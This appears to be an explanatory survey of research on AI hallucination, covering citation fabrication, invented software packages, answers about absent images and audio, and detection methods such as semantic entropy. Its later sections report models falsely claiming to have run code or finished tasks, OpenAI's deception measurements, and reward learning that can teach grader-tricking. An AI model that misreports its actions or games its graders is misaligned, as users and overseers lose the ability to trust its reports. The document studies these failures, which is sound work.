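The choice of questions can affect the hallucination rate even more than the choice of model. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had a rate of about 1 percent, even without web search, on LongFact, which asks for long answers on subjects that many websites cover. GPT-5's rate was 72 percent on Fan and colleagues' questions.

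### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues wrote HalluHard because models scored so well on older tests that the results gave little information about the remaining errors. It has 950 opening questions, 200 on programming and 250 each on law, medical guidelines and scientific research. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and a witness would testify that he told her the night before that he was leaving to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The question is whether the court may hear that testimony. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30.

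Each conversation has three turns. A second language model plays the user, reads the exchange so far and writes two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. Outside programming, the researchers then check the answers as follows:

1. A language model splits each answer into single claims, each with the source cited for it, and the researchers draw five at random.
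2. A program searches the web for the source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs.
3. Another model decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 questions in each of these three fields, which gave up to 1,500 claims per model and field. In programming, they judged whole answers and counted one as a hallucination if it installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

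They tested two leading models both with and without web search. The figures are percentages of claims, or of answers in programming:

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| the same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| the same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

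Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Rates rose for GPT-5.2 in law and for Claude in programming, but those increases could easily be due to chance.

Search helped most with the references themselves. On research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with a missing or wrongly described source from 38.6 to 7.0 percent, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1 to 6.4 percent. Even with search, though, 29.5 percent of Claude's claims and 51.6 percent of GPT-5.2's attributed something to a source that it did not contain.

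Fan and colleagues describe a model that cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test includes "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper's criteria exclude questions whose answers change over time. A student might confirm that the paper exists without checking whether it supports the claim.

These failures occurred partly because the models could find papers online but could not open the PDF files. Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which may explain part of the difference between them. Fan and colleagues suspect that failures without search come from the training text, since many web pages repeat a paper's title while its detailed results may appear only in the paper.

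#### What the 60 percent means

A true claim fails the test if the cited source does not support it, so the 60 percent figure for Claude Opus 4.5 does not mean that 60 percent of what it wrote was false. Without web search, a model has to recall both a fact and a document that states it, and pretraining often removes the link between them. A model might learn a drug's side effects correctly from a textbook and then cite a guideline that omits them. The textbook would support the claim about side effects, but the statement that the guideline lists them would be a fabrication.

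The automatic judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers by hand. Its decisions matched theirs on 97.0 percent of the references but on only 87.9 percent of the decisions about content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5 percent of the content decisions. An error of that size could move a model's rate by several points, but it couldn't account for the gap between the results with and without search.

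More capable models did better. The average without search fell from 85.1 percent for GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, to 71.8 percent for GPT-5 and 58.8 percent for GPT-5.2, both without extended reasoning. HalluHard's best result of about 30 percent is for models from early 2026. By November 2026, three newer models, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, led the general ranking that Tom's Hardware reports.

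Reasoning had a mixed effect. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4 percent with no reasoning, 28.8 percent with a little, 33.5 percent with a medium amount and 25.7 percent with the most. Claude's rate stayed at about 45 percent at every setting. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more sources, which gave them more chances to make errors.

Fabrication rates in law, research and medicine rose as conversations went on. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in a later answer, because earlier answers become part of the model's prompt. In programming the rate fell, perhaps because users' requests narrow from building a whole program to repairing one function.

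#### Obscure subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also gave models 350 short questions about obscure or invented subjects. In art and research, they could use the same wording for obscure real artworks and papers as for invented ones. The models tended to guess about the obscure ones and were more likely to abstain on the invented ones.

An obscure painter's name may be just familiar enough to suppress the refusal, as Karpathy's name was in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

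### Web search in everyday use

Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. The New York Times asked the start-up Oumi to check them with the SimpleQA questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85 percent were right in October, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and 91 percent in February, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

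But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent. Readers who follow the links can't fully confirm these answers there, even though they are true. HalluHard found the same weakness, but this result comes from a different judge and a far more widely used product.

Several of the wrong answers were not inventions. The overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum, drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that disagreed. Google also found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but still reported no record of his induction. Sims adds that a BBC journalist published false information on a blog and found Google repeating it the next day.

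Google called the test flawed, objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi also used its own AI model to check the answers. Sims gives an estimate of more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour, which applies the one-in-ten error rate to some five trillion searches a year. That estimate is much weaker evidence than the test, because it holds only if every search produces an overview and ordinary searches are as hard as questions chosen because a model had failed them.

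Some models have trouble citing a document correctly even when they are given it. Researchers in Beijing and Shanghai built a test called CiteVQA, with 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, and required models to mark the exact paragraph, table or figure that contained each answer. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers alone, but 59 when the citation also had to be right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 76 on the stricter measure.

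### Code that calls things that do not exist

Models sometimes invent software packages, just as they invent references. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, and a model asked for help may write instructions for one that nobody has published. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone can then register the invented name and publish malicious code under it, so that anyone who follows the model's instructions installs that code.

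In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) distinguish fabrications in code from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without replacing the things it refers to. By this test, a sorting program that stops one item too early has an ordinary bug, while importing a nonexistent module is a fabrication, because the program can't work until the import is replaced.

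Tests of programming ability usually give models tasks that have a solution, so a failure could be either a fabrication or an ordinary error. Dasu and colleagues therefore wrote 270 requests that nobody could fulfil. Some name a fictional package or algorithm, some contain contradictory demands, and some ask for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the different items in a stream of any length using a fixed amount of memory. They also wrote 91 similar requests that do have solutions, to catch models that refuse too often. They tested 17 models with between 6.7 and 671 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

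The models produced ungrounded code or claims in response to 54 percent of the impossible requests and refused 31 percent. In most of the remaining cases a sound answer was possible, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. Of the hallucinations, 66 percent were confident fabrications without any warning, or about 36 percent of all responses to impossible requests. In some of the others, the model noted that the package might not exist but wrote the code anyway. The models refused a request that had a solution only once in 1,547 responses.

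One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a fictional JavaScript package for loading a program's settings. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if the package existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, supplied an installation command, examples, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest overall fabrication rate at 23 percent, described another fictional package as a Microsoft product, a detail that would discourage a user from checking.

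Size helped much more with impossible tasks than with nonexistent things. On theoretical impossibilities, the rate fell from 84 percent for models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32 percent for those of 80 billion or more. For made-up packages and features, it fell only from 88 to 61 percent. A larger model may be able to work out that a task contradicts a theorem, but it can't work out by reasoning alone whether a package with a plausible name exists. A program could easily catch nonexistent packages by looking up each name in the registry.

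These results seem to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that models tend to abstain when a subject is completely made up. How the request is framed probably explains part of the difference. In Dasu and colleagues' test, presenting a task as routine work instead of a question raised hallucination by 21 percentage points. The models caught 86 percent of misspelled package names but fabricated instructions for 94 percent of correctly spelled fictional ones. A name like "express-fastrouter" is also made of familiar parts, so a model may treat it as known.

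Most real requests can be fulfilled, so the 54 percent isn't an estimate of how often coding assistants invent things in normal use. The figure also excludes the leading closed models. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 130 of 138.

### Have models stopped inventing references?

Language models often invented references when they answered from memory, according to earlier results collected in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). When researchers asked chatbots for references for medical reviews, the share of hallucinated ones ranged from 28.6 percent for GPT-4 to 91.4 percent for Google's Bard. In a much larger test, GPT-4o generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers, and only 40 to 50 percent of the references existed.

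An analysis from late 2026 suggests that new models cite nonexistent academic sources almost never or not at all. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which recounts a report in Nature, researchers picked 50 widely cited traits of language models from publications between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the prompts that had originally revealed these traits to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the traits, including this one, had mostly disappeared in the newer models, on average about 16 months after they were first described.

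The analysis appeared in a blog post and was not peer reviewed. Using the original prompts makes the comparison fair but the result less general, because developers also read these publications and may have trained their models on similar requests. A model that no longer invents references when asked for five articles on a subject could still invent one in the middle of a long draft.

Other evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* finds that models still hallucinate citations when they can search the web. In HalluHard, 6 to 7 percent of claims on research questions had a faulty reference even with search, although this includes real works cited with wrong details. Both tests are older than the newest models in the re-test, so models may have improved since.

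### An audit of 111 million references

The number of invented references in scientific papers has risen steeply. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from a 10 percent sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers.

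The researchers looked only for titles that do not exist. A program searched for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1 percent. A language model then removed entries that were not academic references, such as news stories, and corrected titles that the software had copied badly. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the 1.54 percent still unmatched.

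A title that is still missing after all this may be perfectly real, for instance if it belongs to an article in a small journal that no database covers. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not try to decide which individual references were fake. They used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline and treated any later increase as hallucination:

invented references ≈ unmatched references − unmatched references expected from the baseline

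Suppose 10 in every 1,000 references had no match in 2021, and 13 in every 1,000 had none in 2025. The estimate for 2025 would be 3 invented references per 1,000, but nobody could tell which of the 13 were invented.

The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose fastest from mid-2024. By August 2025 the estimates were:

| | Share of references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
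| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues' total of 146,932 invented references for 2025 is partly a projection, because they assumed that the trends would continue to the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where they evidently scaled up from their 10 percent sample.

Most of the increase came from papers with only a few unmatched references. The share of arXiv papers in which some references, but no more than a tenth, were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. This looks more like authors accepting a chatbot's suggestions and checking some of them than like wholesale forgery.

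The invented references also look as if models assembled them from likely parts, like the false reference to Lin, Hilton and Evans. The author names they listed were 22.2 percent less likely to match any real researcher in the databases. Those that did match belonged to researchers with 68.8 percent more publications than authors listed in comparable real references.

### How both findings can be true

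The audit ends in August 2025, but the re-test included models from as late as the end of 2026. Papers take months to write and publish, so many in the audit must have involved models from 2024 or earlier. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University quoted by UA.News, adds that authors do not always use the newest models.

Even a very low rate of fabrication can produce many invented references. If the 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central are 0.27 percent of the total, the total is about three million references a month. If authors took a fifth of these from chatbots, the chatbots invented one in a hundred, and nobody noticed, journals would publish 6,000 invented references a month. Someone who tested such a chatbot with a few dozen prompts could well report that it almost never invents a reference.

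The two findings would conflict only if invented references kept increasing in papers written with the latest models. Some later evidence suggests that the rise continued. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* describes an audit in PNAS of half a million papers from January 2023 to March 2026, in which the share of fake references also increased. But the audit ended too early to include papers written with models from the end of 2026.

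That audit found just over 1,100 suspected fakes, far fewer than Zhao and colleagues' estimate implies. A count of suspicious references will be lower than an estimate based on statistical excess if the people counting leave out every doubtful case, and the two audits also covered different papers and periods. Still, the gap is large enough that the direction of the trend is much more certain than its size. A feature in Nature (2026) reports a similar sharp increase across nearly 18,000 papers from three computer-science conferences.

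### What the audit can establish

The increase is hard to explain without language models. It appears in four collections with different subjects and file formats, after almost three years of stable rates. Papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use also had more unmatched references. Across arXiv subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use and hallucinated references was 0.44, so estimated AI use accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields (0.44² = 0.19).

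Some of the excess may have other causes. Researchers whose papers had unmatched references had published much less before 2023 than comparable researchers (62.1 percent less on arXiv). By 2025 they had largely caught up. If chatbots help inexperienced people write more papers, those papers may contain more references that a person mistyped or misremembered. The method would count these as hallucinations, because it assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their earlier level.

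In other ways the audit probably undercounts fabrication. A reference with a real title but invented authors or page numbers passes the check. So does a reference to a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for, which was the more common failure in HalluHard. Zhao and colleagues also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference could pass once enough authors had copied it.

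Such copying seems to happen. The researchers found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for nonexistent publications that other papers already cite. A later model trained on those papers may repeat the invented references as imitative falsehoods.

Editors and moderators stop only some of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of those in arXiv submissions get past the moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv papers that had unmatched references with their journal versions and found that 85.3 percent of those references remained after peer review.

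### Courts, governments and consultancies

The best-known legal case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and his lawyers filed a brief that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, one of Mata's lawyers asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

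Such cases have also involved large institutions, and were still being reported in 2026. Zhao and colleagues cite a New York Times report from April of that year in which a top law firm said that AI hallucinations had created errors in a court filing. They also mention fake citations in a US government report on children's health, and a professor at the University of Hong Kong who stepped down as associate dean after a scandal over AI-generated references. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained nonexistent references and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

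These cases show that fabrications get past professionals who have good reason to check. A longer list would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many briefs and reports people have written with a chatbot's help and without such errors. It also would not show which profession has the worst problem. Zhao and colleagues argue that fabrication is probably more common and harder to catch in legal filings, government reports and clinical notes than in science, because those fields have no comparable index of sources. That is plausible for clinical notes but less convincing for court filings, since legal databases cover past decisions thoroughly and opposing lawyers, like Avianca's, have a strong reason to look up the ones cited.

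## Do models also invent what they were shown, heard or did?

Avianca's lawyers had to search for the court decisions cited in the brief to find out that they did not exist. Some inventions are easier to prove. Suppose Mia Holdner's nephew photographs her birth certificate, the upload fails, and he asks the chatbot to read out the date. If it replies "The certificate gives 23 August", anyone can see from the record of the conversation that it never received a certificate. Similarly, if an assistant reports that it ran a program, people can check the log of its actions to see whether it did.

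A misprint in the training text could not have misled the model about whether this user attached a photograph. The model also can't determine this from what it learned about Holdner. If it had learned her birthday from the school's website, it might correctly answer "1 April", but its claim to have read the date on the certificate would still be invented.

### Pictures that nobody sent

OpenAI tested whether its models would invent answers about charts they had not been shown. It used CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and removed all the charts. In its safety document for GPT-5, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company classed 87 percent of responses from its earlier reasoning model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9 percent of those from the reasoning version of GPT-5.

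OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content from users' requests, making other tasks impossible, and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. The training generalized only partly to other questions. On AbstentionBench, a collection that includes underspecified and unanswerable questions, GPT-5 rightly abstained in 53 percent of cases, up from 44 percent for o3.

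Nor did the improvement last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from December of that year, gives results for the next two models. GPT-5.1 tried to answer about 34 percent of the questions with missing charts. GPT-5.2 tried to answer 54 percent, and 88.8 percent when the prompt had strict output requirements such as "Only output an integer". (These figures count every attempt at an answer, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-5's 9 percent.)

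OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 put following instructions ahead of abstaining. A model told to write only an integer can't say that the chart is missing without breaking that instruction. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient, and the strict format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) ran a broader test on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They asked questions about pictures in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described details of the nonexistent pictures more than 60 percent of the time. When the researchers added the kind of instructions testers commonly use, the rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100 percent.

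The descriptions were specific, down to the numbers on car licence plates. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from five kinds of medical image without supplying the images, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model gave diagnoses of disease more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph of a mole failed to upload, the model could therefore still diagnose melanoma.

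*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers a hypothesis about the cause. Ordinary training data pair each question with its picture, so a model never has to learn what to do when the picture is absent. The paper supposes that the model then fills the gap with the pictures its training made likely:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(picture | question) × p(answer | picture, question)

where the sum runs over all possible pictures. If seven in ten photographs of moles in the training data show a disease, because people seldom publish photographs of healthy skin, the model will diagnose a disease about seven times in ten. This would explain the tilt towards illness that Asadi and colleagues found. It also fits the improvement from o3 to GPT-5, since OpenAI had added the missing case to training.

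A model can also do well on tests about pictures while ignoring the pictures it is given. Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without pictures by its accuracy with them. Across six standard tests, four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their scores on average. The ratio somewhat overstates what models can do without pictures, because on a test with four choices a model that scores 60 percent with pictures would keep 42 percent of its score by choosing at random (25 ÷ 60). Stronger evidence comes from a small text-only model that the researchers trained on questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading models and, on average, human radiologists. So a right answer on such a test is poor evidence that the model used the picture.

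Asadi and colleagues distinguish these "mirages" from hallucinations, which they describe as invented details within a valid situation, such as a false citation in an essay. In a mirage, the situation itself is invented. The distinction is useful because an invented situation affects everything that follows from it, but both are fabrications.

### Speech that nobody spoke

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, turns recorded speech into text. One part of the program analyses the sound and another writes the transcript token by token, much as a chatbot writes an answer.

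Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1 percent of the transcripts, or roughly 130, contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38 percent, or about 50, were harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority. In one clip, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

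Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses, so people who struggle to speak may be the most exposed to them. But when speech is indistinct, listeners can disagree about the words, which can make inventions hard to identify. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that audio without speech avoids this problem, because the correct transcript is empty and any text is an invention.

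In tests by Barański and colleagues (2025), which the same paper cites, the large-v3 version of Whisper produced text for 40.3 percent of non-speech recordings. The text was often an acknowledgement repeated several times or a phrase typical of subtitles. Because the same phrases recur, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collects the most common ones in a "Bag of Hallucinations", which a program can use to find and delete them.

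The rate depends heavily on the sounds in the test. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88 percent for large-v3 on a different collection of sounds, and 72.63 percent for a smaller version. They could also use activity in the part of Whisper that analyses sound to predict whether the model was about to invent something. Altering that activity lowered the rates to 27.33 and 14.11 percent, but slightly increased errors on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80 percent without such an increase in errors.

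Newer systems have the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other speech models wrote text for 25 to 36 percent of recordings of noise. The paper's own model did so for 4.5 percent, though its developers also built the test. The fault may spread, because some developers train new speech models on Whisper's transcripts. If a new model repeated a sentence that Whisper had invented, that would be an imitative falsehood.

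### Actions that never happened

Many assistants can now run programs, search the web and edit files, and then tell the user what they did. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, tested a version of o3 before its release in April 2025 and found that it often described actions it had not taken. The model had no tool for running code in these tests. When a user asked for a random prime number, o3 gave a number that was not prime and claimed to have checked it with a program. When the user objected, it blamed a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

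OpenAI acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or reported tasks as complete when they weren't. To measure this, it gave models a web browser that returned only errors, and programming tasks with an obstacle they couldn't remove, such as missing network access. It also had another model read the private reasoning behind a large sample of ordinary conversations and flag signs of deception. The table shows the percentages that OpenAI counted as deceptive:

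| | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken web browser | 61 | 11 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Impossible programming tasks | 47 | 17 | 17.6 | 25.6 |
| Ordinary conversations | 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 1.6 |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from the first document and those for the later models come from the second, so small differences between the two pairs mean little. The large drop after o3 is much more convincing, although OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on broken tools and impossible tasks too.

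Every row includes behavior other than invented actions. In ordinary conversations, the categories cover false claims about what a tool returned and false claims to be working in the background, but also false citations and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. A model did the flagging. On a set of labelled conversations, 81 percent of its flags were right and it caught 84 percent of the deceptive cases. OpenAI attributes part of the rise in programming with GPT-5.2 to tasks that didn't match the files supplied, where the model tended to write the whole missing program from scratch. This isn't a false report, though the user didn't want it.

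OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a check closer to everyday use. Before release, OpenAI took people's conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. The check also covered two forms of deception that OpenAI had noticed in GPT-5.1, one of which was using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to bring a very significant increase in misbehaviour. This conclusion concerns only the change between models, so an agent could still report unfinished work as finished as often as before.

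### Reasons made up afterwards

A model can also give a false account of how it reached a right answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens.

Their tracing of the computation showed a different method. One pathway estimated the answer as a number near 92. Another used only the final digits, with something like a table entry for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together they produced 95, and the tracing showed no step that carried a 1.

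The same table entry was active in other places where a sum was useful. In a list of references, it helped Haiku calculate from a journal's volume number, 36, that the year should be 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the year became 1998, as they had predicted. This is good evidence that Haiku uses the entry to add. The method misses part of what a model computes, so it can't rule out another pathway that carries the one.

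Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different ways Haiku learned to add and to explain addition. Training adjusted its parameters directly until it added correctly, but it learned to explain addition by predicting explanations written by people, who learn at school to carry the one.

In a harder case, the researchers asked Haiku for a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the tracing suggested that it had guessed. When the prompt added that the user had got 4 by hand, Haiku worked backwards from 4, though its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8 to reach 4. The true value is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's value for the cosine changed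 to match.

People do something similar. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They attributed their choice to the stockings' quality. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such experiments don't observe the cause of their behaviour, but give whatever reason their culture would consider plausible. Haiku's explanation of addition fits that description closely.

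Split-brain patients show the gap more directly. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains to treat epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients a snow scene that reached only the right half of his brain and a chicken claw that reached only the left. From a set of pictures, he chose a shovel with his left hand, which the right half controls, and a chicken with his right. He explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which controls speech, had not received the snow scene, so he could not have given the real reason for choosing the shovel.

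A model, unlike the patient, may have no beliefs to express sincerely, but the experiments show that a speaker can be wrong about its own reasons without hiding anything.

### When would it be deception?

OpenAI counts most of these cases as deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or its actions. This definition applies whether or not the model had access to the truth. In work on honesty and lie detection, Anthropic uses a narrower definition, under which a model is dishonest when it generates statements that it believes to be false. Haiku's story about carrying the 1 is deceptive by OpenAI's definition, but it is probably an invention rather than dishonesty by Anthropic's, because Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has no insight into how it adds.

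To show deception in the narrower sense, researchers would need evidence that the model had registered the truth and then contradicted it. A log can show that no picture arrived, but not that the model registered its absence, since a model can miss what its input contains or lacks, just as it can miscount the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Aparin and colleagues could tell from Whisper's internal activity that it was about to invent something, but even a signal like this isn't enough to call the transcription program a liar, since it has no apparent use for the signal beyond choosing the next token.

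When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, it got fewer answers right than when they didn't mention the absence. If the model had registered the absence all along and was merely pretending, the reminder should have made little difference. This suggests invention, though not very strongly, because being told to guess might change a model's answers for other reasons.

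Private reasoning would be better evidence. If a model's reasoning includes a statement that there is no chart and its answer then describes one, the answer contradicts information the model had just used. OpenAI's monitoring of ordinary conversations looks for such contradictions. Its later missing-chart test checks only whether the model attempts an answer, so it can't distinguish a model that detected that the chart was missing from one that didn't. The reasoning may also be unreliable, as Haiku's cosine example shows.

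There is evidence on both sides for o3's claims about running code. OpenAI warns that reinforcement learning can teach a model to trick the people or programs that grade its work, even when its reasoning indicates uncertainty. Transluce raised another possible cause, which is that the system discarded o3's private reasoning after each reply. When a user asked how it had found the prime number, the model had no record of what it had done, so it had to make something up or admit that it couldn't tell, much like the patient with the shovel. That would explain a false account of its earlier reasoning, but it hardly explains the claim about the MacBook.

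OpenAI's training rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that the chart was missing. This would work whether the model had previously failed to notice or had noticed and answered anyway, so the fall from 87 to 9 percent doesn't show which of the two o3 had been doing.

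## How can a fabrication be detected?

Although a conversation log can show that no photograph arrived, it can't show whether a model learned Mia Holdner's birthday or invented it. To find out, a program can compare the model's answer with its other answers to the same question, look for the date in documents, or examine the model's internal activity while the model is answering.

### Asking the same question ten times

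Holdner's nephew asks again and sees whether the date changes. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measurement called semantic entropy, which works as follows:

1. The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1, so that the answers can vary.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. A second language model judges this with the question in view, which lets "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer.
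3. The program computes the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum is over all the groups. If the token probabilities are not available, the program uses each group's share of the ten answers instead, which works about as well.

Suppose nine of the ten answers mean 1 April and one means 1 May. The semantic entropy is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33. If the answers split evenly among five dates, it is −5 × (0.2 × ln 0.2) = 1.61. Ten different dates would give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. A program that flags anything above 1 would flag the second set of answers but not the first.

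Without the grouping, "1 April", "April 1st" and "the first of April" would count as three answers, and a model that gave the same date every time would appear inconsistent. The grouping can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

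Researchers usually compare detectors by the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. A detector gives each answer a score and flags those above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more errors but also flags more right answers. The ROC curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of right answers flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly picked error scores higher than a randomly picked right answer. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

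Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored an average of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping and 0.70 for a method that has the model judge its own answer. These scores cover all wrong answers, including consistent ones that semantic entropy is not designed to catch.

Checking a biography takes more steps, because two attempts may cover different parts of a person's life. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This method again worked better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

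### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023. It checks a finished text by sampling more responses to the same prompt and measuring how strongly they contradict each sentence of the original. According to *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), the method assumes that supported statements recur across samples while invented ones change.

The table compares the two methods, with SelfCheckGPT simplified to the share of ten samples that contradict the answer on the user's screen:

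| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | Share that contradicts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nine say 1 April, one says 1 May | 0.33 | 0.1 for "1 April", 0.9 for "1 May" |
| Five dates, two samples each | 1.61 | 0.8 for any of the five |
| All ten say 11 April | 0 | 0 for "11 April" |

Semantic entropy gives one score to each question, so a user who got the stray answer "1 May" would see the same low score as one who got "1 April". SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence, so it would flag "1 May", but it can't show which of several details in a sentence is wrong.

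One part of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a related system, just counts words. It pools the samples with the answer under test and estimates

p(word) = (number of times it occurs + 1) ÷ (total words + number of different words)

Suppose ten samples read "She was born in April" and the answer being tested reads "She was born in August". Together they contain 55 words, six of them distinct, so "April" has a probability of 11/61, or 18 percent, and "August" has a probability of 2/61, or 3 percent. The rare word makes the answer suspicious. The system also adds together the probabilities of words with very similar meanings. This allows for synonyms, but it could hide the error here if the system treated the names of months as similar.

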